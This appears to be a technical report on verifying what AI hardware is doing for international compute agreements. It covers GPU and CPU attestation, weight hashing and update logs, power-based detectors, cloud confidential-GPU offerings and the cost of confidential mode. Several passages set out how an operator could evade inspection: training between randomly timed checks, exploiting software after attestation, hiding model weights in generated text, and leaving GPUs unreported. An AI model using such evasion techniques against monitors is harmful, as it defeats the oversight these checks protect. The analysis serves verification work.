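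If a server's weights can be replaced while it runs, a hash taken at start-up is not enough to identify the weights it later uses. In vLLM's *rlhf http nccl* example, the server starts with dummy weights, generates nonsense, and then receives the real weights over the network. The server's version label doesn't reliably identify the weights either, because the training program can change the label and the weights independently.

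If the image has no training program, the inspector may conclude that the node is generating output or idle, but only after ruling out a second program on the same GPUs, because vLLM can receive weights from a training program that shares its GPU. The inspector also can't tell from the image why new weights arrive. They may come from a training run that uses this node's answers, or the company may have released a better model.

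### A serving image whose answers train another model

Nodes that answer users and nodes that generate training data can run almost the same software. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 106 billion weights. The nodes that generated training data ran vLLM behind the same kind of interface that OpenAI's customers use. The team added a command to load the latest weights and another to restore the original ones. The training program ran on other GPUs.

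The two groups of GPUs can be in different buildings. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system in which scattered machines receive new weights over the internet and return their answers to the training machines. The scattered machines do most of the computing, and some can use consumer GPUs.

A company can also save the answers as a fixed set of training data, and then the generating nodes need no new weights. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, studied the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to generate training data and select problems, compared with 1.5 million for the final training runs. The hours are not directly comparable because the supercomputer had different chips, but the generation was clearly a large job.

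In all these arrangements, the inspector may conclude that a node generated output from a particular model. The quote does not cover what happens to the output afterward, and even the company may not know that at the time. It can store its answers to users today and decide next year to train on them.

### A fixed training image

If the image starts one training program and does nothing else, the inspector may conclude that the node is training or idle. The inspector can be fairly confident of this if the program trains only on stored text.

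A reinforcement learning program is harder to classify because it generates answers as well as training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which every GPU alternates between the two. If such a program also accepted outside requests, the operator could keep it generating and use it to serve users.

The image also doesn't show how much training took place. A program can do nearly all the work of training and leave the model unchanged. The test recordings in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) included fine-tuning runs that discarded every update.

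### A serving image with fixed weights

An inspector learns the most from the published image in the earlier example, provided that it also cannot accept new weights after start-up. The inspector can then conclude that the attested GPUs did not change any model's weights while this image controlled them.

Such a node would also be poorly suited to reinforcement learning, because its answers come from an old version of the model once the training program has updated it. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that training systems can use somewhat outdated answers but have to limit their age or correct for it. The operator could restart the node with each new version, but every restart would put a new hash in the quote. The node could still generate a fixed set of training data.

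| Image | What the inspector may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| General, with PyTorch and a shell | The node can train or serve | Which job it is doing |
| Serving, accepts new weights | The node is generating or idle, if nothing in the image can train | Whether the new weights come from a training run that uses its answers |
| Serving, with answers used for training elsewhere | The node is generating or idle | Who uses the answers, and for what |
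| Fixed training | The node is training or idle, or possibly serving if the program also generates | How much it trains, and whether the updates are kept |
| Serving, fixed weights and no update path | The node is generating from the declared model or idle, and changes no weights | Whether the answers become training data |

### Why reinforcement learning is mostly generation

A reinforcement learning program usually generates several answers to each problem because it learns by comparing them. In a common method called GRPO, the program gives each answer a reward *r* and calculates its advantage:

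advantage = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation + *ε*)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards for the same problem, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model answers a problem 16 times, and 4 right answers earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. If all 16 answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though the GPUs did all the work of generating them.

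An update with 100 problems, 16 answers each and 10,000 tokens per answer needs 16 million tokens. The model has to write each answer one token at a time, but the training program can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. A few long answers can also delay the whole update. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), one model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time.

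Several studies have measured how much of reinforcement learning is generation. *History Rhymes* (2025) gives timings for a math model and a coding model. Gholipour and colleagues ran a test with recorded requests from a working service. Morrison and colleagues estimated the energy used for Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the number of machines. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller system that sends new weights to its generating GPUs after every update.

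| Source | What it counts | Share used for generation |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Time, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% for code, 91% for math |
| *History Rhymes* | Time, with limits of 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Time in the first stage, smaller and larger model | 37% and 23% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Time in the second stage, smaller and larger model | 81% and 87% |
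| Gholipour and colleagues | Time, with ordinary and longer reasoning | 49% and 58% |
| Morrison and colleagues | Energy for the reasoning model's training after the shared stages | 87% |
| *Olmo 3* | Machines, 20 of 28 | 71% |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | GPUs, 16 of 24 | 67% |

Generation takes up most of the time when answers are long, but its share can fall below half. In the first stage of CantoneseLLM v2, the larger model's weight updates took longer than generation.

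Generation's share of the work also depends on the unit used to measure it. Olmo 3's training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for answers, so a count of machines understates generation's share. Counting arithmetic operations gives a much lower share. A standard estimate is two operations per weight for each token generated and six for each token used in training. If the program trains on every answer, generation accounts for 2 / (2 + 6) = 25% of the operations.

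### What counts as training

Morrison and colleagues call the generating part of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment." An inspector who visited one of the run's 28 machines at random would have had a 71% chance of finding one that was only generating. Whether that machine counts as training depends on how the agreement defines training.

A narrow definition counts only machines that change weights as training, which covers 8 of the 28. It is the easiest definition to verify, because an attested image can show that a machine changes no weights. But a company could keep most of its reinforcement learning machines outside the limit, or move generation to nodes it declares as serving.

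A definition that covers every machine working for a training run includes all 28 machines. It matches what a limit on building better models is meant to restrict, but it requires the inspector to have evidence about the connections between machines.

An agreement could go further and count the generation of data for later training. That would include the supercomputer hours, and perhaps ordinary serving if the company later trains on the answers. An inspector can hardly verify at the time whether outputs will be used for training, because the company may not have decided yet.

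The middle definition seems the most useful, with stored training data treated separately. The agreement would also have to specify a unit for its limit. A limit that left out generation would miss most of the Olmo 3 run if measured in GPU-hours, but a much smaller part if measured in arithmetic operations.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves open how finely to define a type of workload. It gives the example of a model that will produce very similar chip activity whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Chip activity would probably also be very similar whether a model was solving math problems for students or for a training program.

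Training requests may differ from customers' requests. Gholipour and colleagues note that a training program has its whole batch of problems at the start, returns to the same problems later, and often needs the probability of each token along with the text. An attested program that logs requests could report these patterns. However, companies also run large batches for paying customers, and a training program can spread its requests out. INTELLECT-3's system starts a new request whenever one finishes, which keeps the load constant. It is harder for a training program to avoid changing the weights frequently.

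### Hashing the weights

If the serving program hashes its weights at 9:00 and again at 17:00, and both hashes are e5c9, the declared model was in memory at both times. The weights could still have been changed in between and then restored. Restoring them is easy, since INTELLECT-3's servers have a command for it, which the team used between experiments. Matching hashes rule out a temporary change only if the image has no update path or records every change.

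Different hashes show that the weights changed, but not where the new ones came from or how large the change was. The frequency of changes is more informative. In CantoneseLLM v2's second stage, the larger model took about 15 minutes per update, which would produce almost 100 different hashes a day, while a company that releases a new model every month would produce one a month.

The hashes have to cover everything that affects the output. A LoRA adapter leaves the main weights unchanged, so the image must hash adapters separately. vLLM can convert weights to a lower-precision format after receiving them, so the image should hash them before the conversion if the inspector wants to compare the hash with that of a declared file.

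Hashing could be too slow for large models. At the speed measured for Laminator, hashing 140 gigabytes would take 26 minutes. Splitting the work among 64 processor cores could reduce this to about 24 seconds.

### Recording every update

The image can add an entry to a signed log whenever weights or adapters change, with the time, the sender and the new hash. This would catch a company that swaps the weights and then restores them, which comparing only two moments could miss. It would also show the steady series of updates typical of reinforcement learning.

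Researchers have proposed several such records for training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "training transcripts," Shavit's earlier proposal to save copies of the weights during training. The AFTUNE system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) goes further and lets a customer check the calculations. The provider records and hashes intermediate results during fine-tuning and inference. The customer then picks a part of the job, recalculates it in a protected environment, and compares the results, which would not match if the provider had substituted another model.

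An inspector can learn from such a log which weights a node used and when, but not what happened to the answers. Signed receipts for each job could help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes combining them into a description of how a finished model was produced, which an inspector could use to trace a declared training run back to the nodes that generated its data. If the training run is undeclared, there is no training receipt to link those nodes to.

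### Limiting data in and out

A limit on outgoing data can stop a company from moving a trained model out of a node, but it does little to stop training data from leaving. The 16 million tokens in the example above come to about 64 megabytes of text, less than a two-thousandth of the 140 gigabytes in a model with 70 billion weights. A limit low enough to block the text would also block ordinary serving.

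Limiting incoming data is more promising. Sending 100 problems of 500 tokens each takes only 200 kilobytes, but a generating node in a reinforcement learning run also needs new weights, or at least the changes to them. Gholipour and colleagues list one system that relies on fewer than 2% of the weights changing at each step. For a model with 70 billion weights, those changes could still take up to 2.8 gigabytes per step, plus a list of which weights changed. A node that serves only text could work under a much lower limit, although one that accepts long videos could not.

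A company might also hide a model's weights inside text that looks like normal answers. An inspector can rerun the declared model and check whether it could have produced the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that checking only the model's internal calculations is not enough, because a provider could write arbitrary text and then calculate matching values for it. The check must also cover how the model chose each token. These checks don't stop anyone from using genuine answers as training data.

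*Beyond Training* discusses certificates that would link each answer to its input, the weights and the protected environment. It finds no company that offers them and rates them as still needing research and development. The recipient could still train a model on a certified answer.

The image could instead encrypt each answer for a registered user, so that the operator can't read it. This would help if the inspector could check who the users are. Otherwise the company's training program could register as one.

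### How long an attestation remains informative

A quote covers only what the VM had loaded and recorded by the time the CPU signed it. A second quote can also cover the time between the two quotes, but only if the inspector knows the same VM kept running and kept its GPUs.

The image can provide this evidence by creating a new signing key at every start and never saving it to disk. If the VM signs with the same key at 9:00 and at 17:00, it hasn't restarted in between. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which the inspector sends a password at start-up, the machine keeps it only in memory, and the inspector asks for it later. The owner could still pause the VM and use the GPUs for something else, so the program should also check that its encrypted session with each GPU has stayed open.

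Run-time registers show whether the software recorded any changes in that period. Suppose loading the declared weights brings a register to e5c9. Loading other weights would change it to 3d70, and reloading the original ones would change it again, to a8b2. The register can't return to e5c9 without a restart, and a restart would change the key. If the key and register are the same at 9:00 and 17:00, and the image records every update, the inspector can apply the conclusion to the whole eight hours.

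Known software does not settle what the job is if somebody exploits a flaw in it while it runs, because the registers record only what the software adds to them. An attacker who took control at noon could train a model until 17:00 and still return the expected values.

Without proof that the VM kept running, the inspector has to rely on repeated checks. If checks come at fixed times once an hour, the operator could train for 50 minutes and restart the serving image before the next one. Random timing prevents this. With an average of *r* checks per hour, the chance that at least one falls within *t* hours of hidden training is

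1 − e^(−*rt*)

With one check per hour on average, ten minutes of hidden training has a 15% chance of detection, and six hours has a 99.8% chance. Splitting the six hours into short periods doesn't help the operator, because the chance depends on the total time.

The calculation assumes that the node can't switch back before it has to answer, so the deadline must be shorter than the time needed to restart the image. Honest nodes will sometimes miss such a deadline. Intel notes that a delay at NVIDIA's verification service can outlast the nonce's validity, and recommends that software retry. Baker and colleagues add that random remote checks may not work at a site that is cut off from outside networks for security.

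A sensor outside the machine can monitor it continuously. Kimpson measured the current drawn by an H200 and trained a detector only on the activity the operator had declared: reading prompts, generating answers and idling. He then hid 188 short periods of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within declared serving. The detector detected all of them, usually within about three seconds, while hourly attestation would have missed most.

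The test used one GPU and a model with only 168 million weights. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate a site with 1,000 GPUs would have about 2,700 a day. The detector also depends on clean recordings of the declared work. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold made it miss one disguised run completely. Attestation could help, because an inspector could make the recordings while a fixed serving image controls the GPU.

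The detector would probably not flag a node generating answers for reinforcement learning, since generating answers is exactly what the operator has declared.

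## Which confidential GPUs can be rented, and who can ask for their reports

An inspector can use attestation only if the machine produces it and whoever controls the evidence hands it over. As of late 2026, Microsoft and Google rent out confidential GPUs one at a time, and the tenant, not the cloud company, requests the reports.

### What the clouds offer

Microsoft Azure was the first cloud provider to offer confidential H100s, according to Su's NVIDIA blog post *Now in General Availability*. Microsoft lists one family of these machines, in which each VM has 40 AMD processor cores and one H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory. In *NCCads H100 v5 series*, Microsoft suggests using them for jobs such as data analysis and batch inference. At 16 bytes per weight, 94 gigabytes could hold a training job for a model with just under 6 billion weights.

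One of Google's two confidential GPU machines combines an H100 with Intel TDX. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can rent it only as spot capacity, which Google can take back at any time, or for a fixed period of at most seven days. Neither option suits a training run that lasts weeks, although a program that saves its progress could continue on another machine.

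Google's other machine has an RTX PRO 6000, the Blackwell chip without NVLink. Customers can rent it on demand, and it is available in 36 of Google's zones, compared with three for the confidential H100. It was in preview in the summer, but dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026) reported on 21 October that it was generally available.

The RTX PRO 6000 machine uses AMD's older SEV, not SEV-SNP. SEV encrypts a VM's memory but does not stop a hostile hypervisor from tampering with it. SEV-SNP added that protection and the signed report that a running VM can request. The confidential GPU that is easiest to rent from Google therefore comes with weaker evidence about the software that controls it.

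Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out multi-node clusters on both machines. It also rules out attaching TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to a confidential VM, so a customer who trains a model on TPUs in Google's cloud cannot produce this kind of evidence.

There is much less information about the specialist clouds. Corvex says it attests both the CPU and the GPUs of its B200 machines through Intel Trust Authority. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but gives no GPU models or numbers. The table starts with the machines that customers can rent.

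| Provider and machine | GPUs per confidential VM | CPU technology | Status | Several nodes together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, NCCads H100 v5 | One H100 | AMD SEV-SNP | Generally available | Unclear |
| Google Cloud, A3 High | One H100 | Intel TDX | Generally available, but only as spot capacity or for up to seven days | No |
| Google Cloud, G4 | One RTX PRO 6000 | AMD SEV | Generally available by October 2026 | No |
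| Corvex, HGX B200 | Up to eight B200s | Intel TDX | In production, according to the company | Unclear |
| Google Cloud, A4X Max | No confidential VM; 72 GPUs in a rack | NVIDIA Grace | Announced for Confidential Bare Metal | Planned for a whole rack |
| CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale | Not specified | Not specified | Named as supporting NVIDIA's technology | Unclear |
| Firmus, GMI Cloud, IBM Cloud, IREN, Lambda, SpaceXAI, Vultr | Not specified | Not specified | Named as adopters | Unclear |

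The confidential machines with published specifications suit serving and small training jobs much better than large training runs. Google plans to install up to 960,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, according to dpa-AFX. The first customer for these machines used them for reinforcement learning research. Google has only announced plans for confidential computing across a whole rack.

The bare-metal plans also raise a question about CPU evidence. Sina reports that NVIDIA has extended its confidential computing to racks that combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace CPUs. Grace cannot host a confidential VM, so an inspector would need to know what replaces the CPU quote.

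### A test on Google Cloud

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes an independent test of Google's H100 machine, which was then in private preview. The Greek security company CENSUS ran the test to find out whether attestation could cover the CPU and GPU together.

CENSUS successfully verified the CPU's TDX quotes, both through Intel Trust Authority and by hand with Intel's public certificates. It then tried to calculate the expected measurements in advance, as an inspector would have to. It built an Ubuntu image, predicted the value of register 1, and found the same value in the quote. It did not predict register 0, which varies more from one boot to the next.

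CENSUS could reproduce the launch measurement with a Google tool, but Google does not publish the source code of the measured firmware. A match therefore shows that the VM started with Google's firmware, but it does not show what the firmware does. The same problem affects the Intel program that isolates confidential VMs, because CENSUS found no way to rebuild it from source code and compare the hashes.

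The GPU attestation also worked, but Intel's combined check did not, because of a compatibility problem on Google Cloud. CENSUS joined the two by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program inside the confidential VM.
2. The server program creates a key pair and a certificate. It puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the free field of a CPU quote.
3. The client checks the quote, opens an encrypted connection, and confirms that the server program is using the same certificate.
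4. The server program checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, is not in developer mode, and is ready for work. It then attests the GPU with a second nonce, which it chooses itself, and sends the client the result.
5. The client checks the result and uploads the job.

As with the binding program described earlier, an inspector could rely on this only if the CPU quote covered the server program. The server program also chooses the second nonce here.

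The job arrives after the CPU has signed the quote, so the quote cannot identify the job or show whether it is training or serving. A tenant who forwarded this evidence would prove only that a protected machine was ready to accept a job.

In CENSUS's tests, an NVIDIA driver newer than the recommended one crashed the VM, and an attempt to divide the H100 into smaller virtual GPUs failed for reasons CENSUS could not determine. CENSUS also notes that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a machine's quotes, so Intel could give a false quote a valid signature, though CENSUS considers this unlikely.

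Google's products have changed since the test. *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026) reports that Intel Trust Authority and Hopper GPUs are now generally available in Confidential Space, a Google product that runs a customer's container and identifies it in the attestation result. This could solve the problem of the unidentified job, but someone would have to repeat the test to confirm that the combined check now works.

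### Who can request and forward the evidence

A request for a GPU report normally goes through the kernel driver, which runs inside the confidential VM. On Google Cloud, the tenant installs this driver and has administrator rights in the VM. The arrangement on Azure is similar. Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) said customers could start attestation requests themselves.

| Party | Can it request a report? | What it learns |
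|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Yes, from both the CPU and the GPU | Everything in the reports, and which job is running |
| Cloud provider | Not through the tenant's VM | Which machines it rented out, to whom, and for how long |
| NVIDIA's verification service | No, it checks what others send | The GPU's identity and firmware, and the CPU measurements if the tenant sends them |
| Inspector | Only with the tenant's cooperation | Whatever the tenant forwards |

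The tenant can forward a report to anyone, but an outsider who wants proof that the report is new has to supply the nonce. The tenant can also refuse the outsider's request or forward only the reports that look good.

NVIDIA may be better placed than the cloud provider to learn about the job. NVIDIA says its attestation service checks the GPU report and the CPU measurements together. If a tenant sends both, NVIDIA receives hashes of the VM's software and could recognize a published serving image. A government might therefore ask NVIDIA for records, if the company keeps them. A tenant could avoid sending NVIDIA these hashes by checking the measurements locally.

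Some outsiders already receive this evidence because they have something the tenant needs. NVIDIA's recommended design for running a company's model on somebody else's machines keeps the model's decryption key in a separate service, which releases the key only after attestation. According to NVIDIA, Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' premises.

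Users can also have this kind of leverage. NVIDIA says Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. A server that fails attestation gets no user data, so the operator has a strong reason to cooperate.

An inspector has no model key or private data to withhold until a company supplies a report, so a law, treaty or rental contract would have to require one. For example, it could require the company to return a report containing the inspector's nonce before using a large group of GPUs.

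### Fleet monitoring and out-of-band attestation

NVIDIA also offers attestation to GPU owners through a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's new GPU fleet intelligence platform* (2026), the service became generally available in May at no charge. The owner installs a program, called an agent, on each machine. It sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, where the owner can view them on a dashboard. NVIDIA says the service also checks each GPU's integrity against the reference manifests.

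The readings could be more useful to an inspector than the integrity check. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the software, they include power, utilization, memory bandwidth and the condition of the links between GPUs. They overlap with the driver readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognize training. An inspector with access to the dashboard might be able to run a similar classifier on thousands of GPUs without installing any sensors.

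But the owner controls the machine that runs the agent. NVIDIA says the agent signs its integrity evidence using certificates on the device. This makes a GPU's identity hard to fake but does not prove that the power readings are genuine.

Fleet Intelligence probably works without confidential mode, although the evidence is indirect. NVIDIA offers it to data center customers in general, and its agent uses NVIDIA's attestation toolkit, which works on GPUs outside confidential mode. Nertney and Gilson also describe fleet intelligence as an extension of attestation to "new modes and device types." According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, the service monitors Hopper GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the H100s that Microsoft and Google rent out would get no integrity check from it.

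If a GPU belongs to a confidential VM, the tenant would have to install the agent, because the driver is inside the VM.

Out-of-band attestation could avoid this dependence on the tenant, because the request reaches the GPU through a separate management connection, such as one through the small management computer on the motherboard, instead of through the tenant's operating system. Nertney and Gilson list it among the ways NVIDIA is extending attestation, but they don't specify in their abstract which GPUs will support it or whether a tenant can block it.

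If this kind of check works on rented machines, a cloud company could verify the firmware of every GPU it owns without asking its tenants, and an inspector could ask the cloud company for the results. The reports would help count the GPUs but not identify the jobs running on them. An AI company that owns its data center would also control the management computers.

### GPUs that send no report

Suppose a data center has 1,000 GPUs and its owner gives an inspector valid evidence for 900 of them. Every CPU quote matches a published serving image, and the 900 GPU reports all have different identifiers. The inspector can conclude that 900 GPUs were serving or idle, but learns nothing about the other 100, which could be switched off, awaiting repair or training a model.

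Without an independent count, the inspector would not know that the 100 GPUs exist. The owner could claim to have 900 GPUs, and all the evidence would be consistent with that. Fleet Intelligence would not expose the claim, because the dashboard described in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows only machines whose GPUs the owner has enrolled. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that customers install the software themselves, so a company hiding GPUs can leave it off those machines.

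How much the missing GPUs matter depends on their number more than on their share of the total. In 30 days, 100 GPUs provide

100 × 24 × 30 = 72,000 GPU-hours

The final training runs for Olmo 3 took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, so 100 similar GPUs would need almost 21 months to do the same work. If a data center with 100,000 GPUs also left out 10%, the missing 10,000 GPUs could do it in a little over six days.

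A gap in the reports is also weak evidence of cheating as long as many honest data centers have gaps. As an invented example, suppose 70% of honest data centers fail to report at least a tenth of their GPUs, because the machines are too old or confidential mode is off, and every data center hiding a training run has a gap that large too. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, so finding a gap raises the probability of hidden training from 50% to only 59%. If attestation were legally required and only 5% of honest data centers still had such a gap, the ratio would be 20 and the probability would rise from 50% to 95%.

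An inspector can look for missing GPUs in several ways, including checking an electricity meter, which might reveal them if they are running. The eight-GPU server in the earlier power example used 7.1 kilowatts in all, so 100 GPUs in such servers would add about 89 kilowatts to the building's load.

The inspector could also walk through the building, pick GPUs at random, and check whether each one's identifier appears in the reports. If 100 of the 1,000 GPUs are missing from the reports, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them:

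1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

Sampling works only in buildings that the inspector knows about. To find GPUs at an undeclared site, the inspector would need sales or import records, and those records would also have to cover resales.

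## What confidential mode costs in training, on one machine and across many

The combined CPU and GPU evidence described earlier depends on confidential mode, because the program that binds the two relies on the driver's encrypted session with each GPU. A company that uses this evidence to attest a training run must therefore accept any slowdown the mode causes. In 2026, two companies measured training steps on single machines that took about 13% and 48% longer in confidential mode. If a run that normally costs $10 million in GPU time slowed by the same amounts, it would cost another $1.3 million or $4.8 million. There seems to be no public measurement for training across many machines, which is how companies train their largest models.

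### Where the time goes

Confidential mode hardly affects arithmetic. Yin and Wang found in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) that matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed on a B300 with the mode on. The GPU calculates with unencrypted data inside its own protected memory, so it has nothing to encrypt until data leaves the chip. The memory may be slightly slower. Phala, the company where Yin and Wang work, reports 91% of normal speed for a memory test in *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), its summary of their paper.

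Confidential mode mainly slows communication. For example, it encrypts the command that the CPU sends to start each GPU kernel. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, reports that submitting one command on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on. The time rose to about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs in the machine were in confidential mode.

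Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found a similar increase on a B300, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, while on Hopper the time only doubled. They work at Tinfoil, the start-up that serves models on confidential GPUs. Most of the extra time went into preparation before the encryption, and they could not explain why this preparation takes longer on Blackwell.

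A training step can involve thousands of kernels. If it has 10,000 and each submission takes 12 microseconds longer, the extra time is

10,000 × 12 microseconds = 0.12 seconds

A delay of 0.12 seconds is less than 1% of a 14-second step but 12% of a one-second step. The CPU can often hide the delay by submitting kernels while the GPU is still running earlier ones, but when the kernels are many and small, the GPU finishes them too quickly and has to wait for more.

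Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a fixed sequence of kernels as a CUDA graph, which the CPU starts with one command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a program that imitates one step of text generation using about 181 kernels. Confidential mode made the step take 2.4 times as long when the CPU submitted each kernel separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph. Without the graph, the added delay averages about 20 microseconds per kernel, so the 12 microseconds they measured for a single submission probably underestimates the delay in a real program.

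Confidential mode slows data transfers between the CPU and the GPU much more than it slows arithmetic. On the B200, large encrypted transfers reached about 10 gigabytes per second, because only one CPU core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU. Adding threads did not help, and with 16, transfers to the GPU fell to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid report only 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 outside it.

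The type of CPU memory may explain some of this variation. Transfers are usually fastest from pinned memory, which stays in a fixed place so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode slowed pinned-memory transfers on a B300 from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, while ordinary-memory transfers slowed only from 19.2 to 15.0. A program tuned for normal GPUs may therefore be using the slower kind of memory in confidential mode.

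Training on one machine sends little data over this path, because the weights stay on the GPUs and the text in each batch is small. The path matters more when loading a model. According to Phala, loading a 120-billion-weight model onto a confidential B300 took 287 seconds. Its engineers cut this to 8.4 seconds, partly by opening several CUDA contexts (separate sessions between a program and the GPU) and sending part of the model through each.

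The GPUs also communicate with each other over NVLink, which Blackwell encrypts in hardware. In an all-reduce, the GPUs add up their adjustments to the weights and each receives the total. Asad and Grunseid measured this on four B200s and found that the speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. They describe the loss as 10%, but their figures give

(185 − 156) / 185 = 16%

The reported loss for all-to-all, an exchange in which every GPU sends different data to every other one, is 10%, but the reported drop in speed from 149 to 130 gigabytes per second is 13%. Very short messages took about four times as long, 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

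Encryption is only part of the reason the exchanges are slower. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on B300s and 9 to 13 microseconds on H200s, even though H200s don't encrypt NVLink traffic. They suspect that the GPU's firmware does extra work for every exchange.

Confidential mode also disables multicast on Blackwell, a feature that lets the NVSwitch chips do the adding in an all-reduce. The switches are outside the protected area and must not receive readable data, so the GPUs must do the adding themselves. Verma and Drean give this as one reason Blackwell loses more speed than Hopper. However, NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 list the multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode too, which casts doubt on that explanation.

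### A study with emulated encryption

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest slowdowns. It covers data-parallel training, in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples, and the GPUs then combine their adjustments with an all-reduce.

A common way to do this arranges the GPUs in a ring. With *n* GPUs, each GPU divides its adjustments into *n* pieces. The GPUs pass pieces around the ring for *n* − 1 rounds to add them up, then for another *n* − 1 rounds to share the totals. If the links are encrypted, each GPU has to encrypt one piece and decrypt another in every round. PyTorch starts a new all-reduce whenever it has collected enough adjustments, without waiting for the backward pass to finish. If it does this *k* times in a training step, Lee and colleagues count

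4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

encryptions and decryptions, including the checks for tampering. GPT-2 XL, an older language model, needed 142 all-reduces per step, which comes to 1,704 operations on four GPUs. ResNet-50, a small image model, needed five all-reduces and 60 operations.

On four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average with confidential mode as without it, and GPT-2 XL's steps took 41.6 times as long. On eight GPUs, GPT-2 XL's steps took 81.8 times as long.

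These figures come from tests using GPU programs that Lee and colleagues wrote to encrypt and check the messages, because NVIDIA had not yet released a suitable driver. Verma and Drean describe this as using "emulated drivers". The figures do not describe either of NVIDIA's multi-GPU modes, since Blackwell encrypts and checks messages in hardware and Hopper's eight-GPU mode does neither.

Lee and colleagues compared their emulation with a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times differed by an average of 1.3% for the language models and by up to 16% for the image models. The comparison used only one GPU, so it did not test the encryption between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown in their results.

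The GPT-2 tests also gave each GPU only one example per step, so each step had little computation and the overhead took up a larger share of its time. If each all-reduce on a real B300 took an extra 15 microseconds, 142 of them would add only about two milliseconds to a step, plus the time lost to lower bandwidth.

The study is still useful for its finding that fewer, larger exchanges reduce the cost. Lee and colleagues increased the amount of data in each all-reduce from 44 to 430 megabytes, which reduced the number of transfers from 145 to 9. Each transfer cost 1.6 times as much, so the total cost fell to

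9 × 1.6 / 145 = 10%

of what it had been. They write that GPT-2 XL on four GPUs was then 3.03 times slower than normal. Their figures don't quite agree, because they also write that the change made training 7.31 times faster, which would leave it about 5.7 times slower than normal.

### Measurements on real machines

Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight real GPUs in confidential mode, as did Verma and Drean. Asad and Grunseid report the time per step, while Verma and Drean report the loss of throughput, or how much less training the machine did per second. If a step takes 25% longer, throughput falls by only 20%, because 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. The table converts the results so that they can be compared.

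| Source and machine | Training job | Increase in step time | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13% | 12% |
| Same | Same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% | 19% |
| Same | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 11% | 10% |
| Verma and Drean, eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% | 18% |
| Same | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% | 32% |
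| Verma and Drean, eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% | 21% |
| Same | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% | 30% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialized parts.

Asad and Grunseid summarize confidential mode's training overhead as 10% to 13%, which leaves out their 8-bit result. They explain that result by saying that 8-bit numbers shorten the calculation, so communication takes up a larger share of the step. But with confidential mode off, the 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 13.95 seconds for the 16-bit step. Something else must have slowed the 8-bit job, and confidential mode may have made that slowdown worse.

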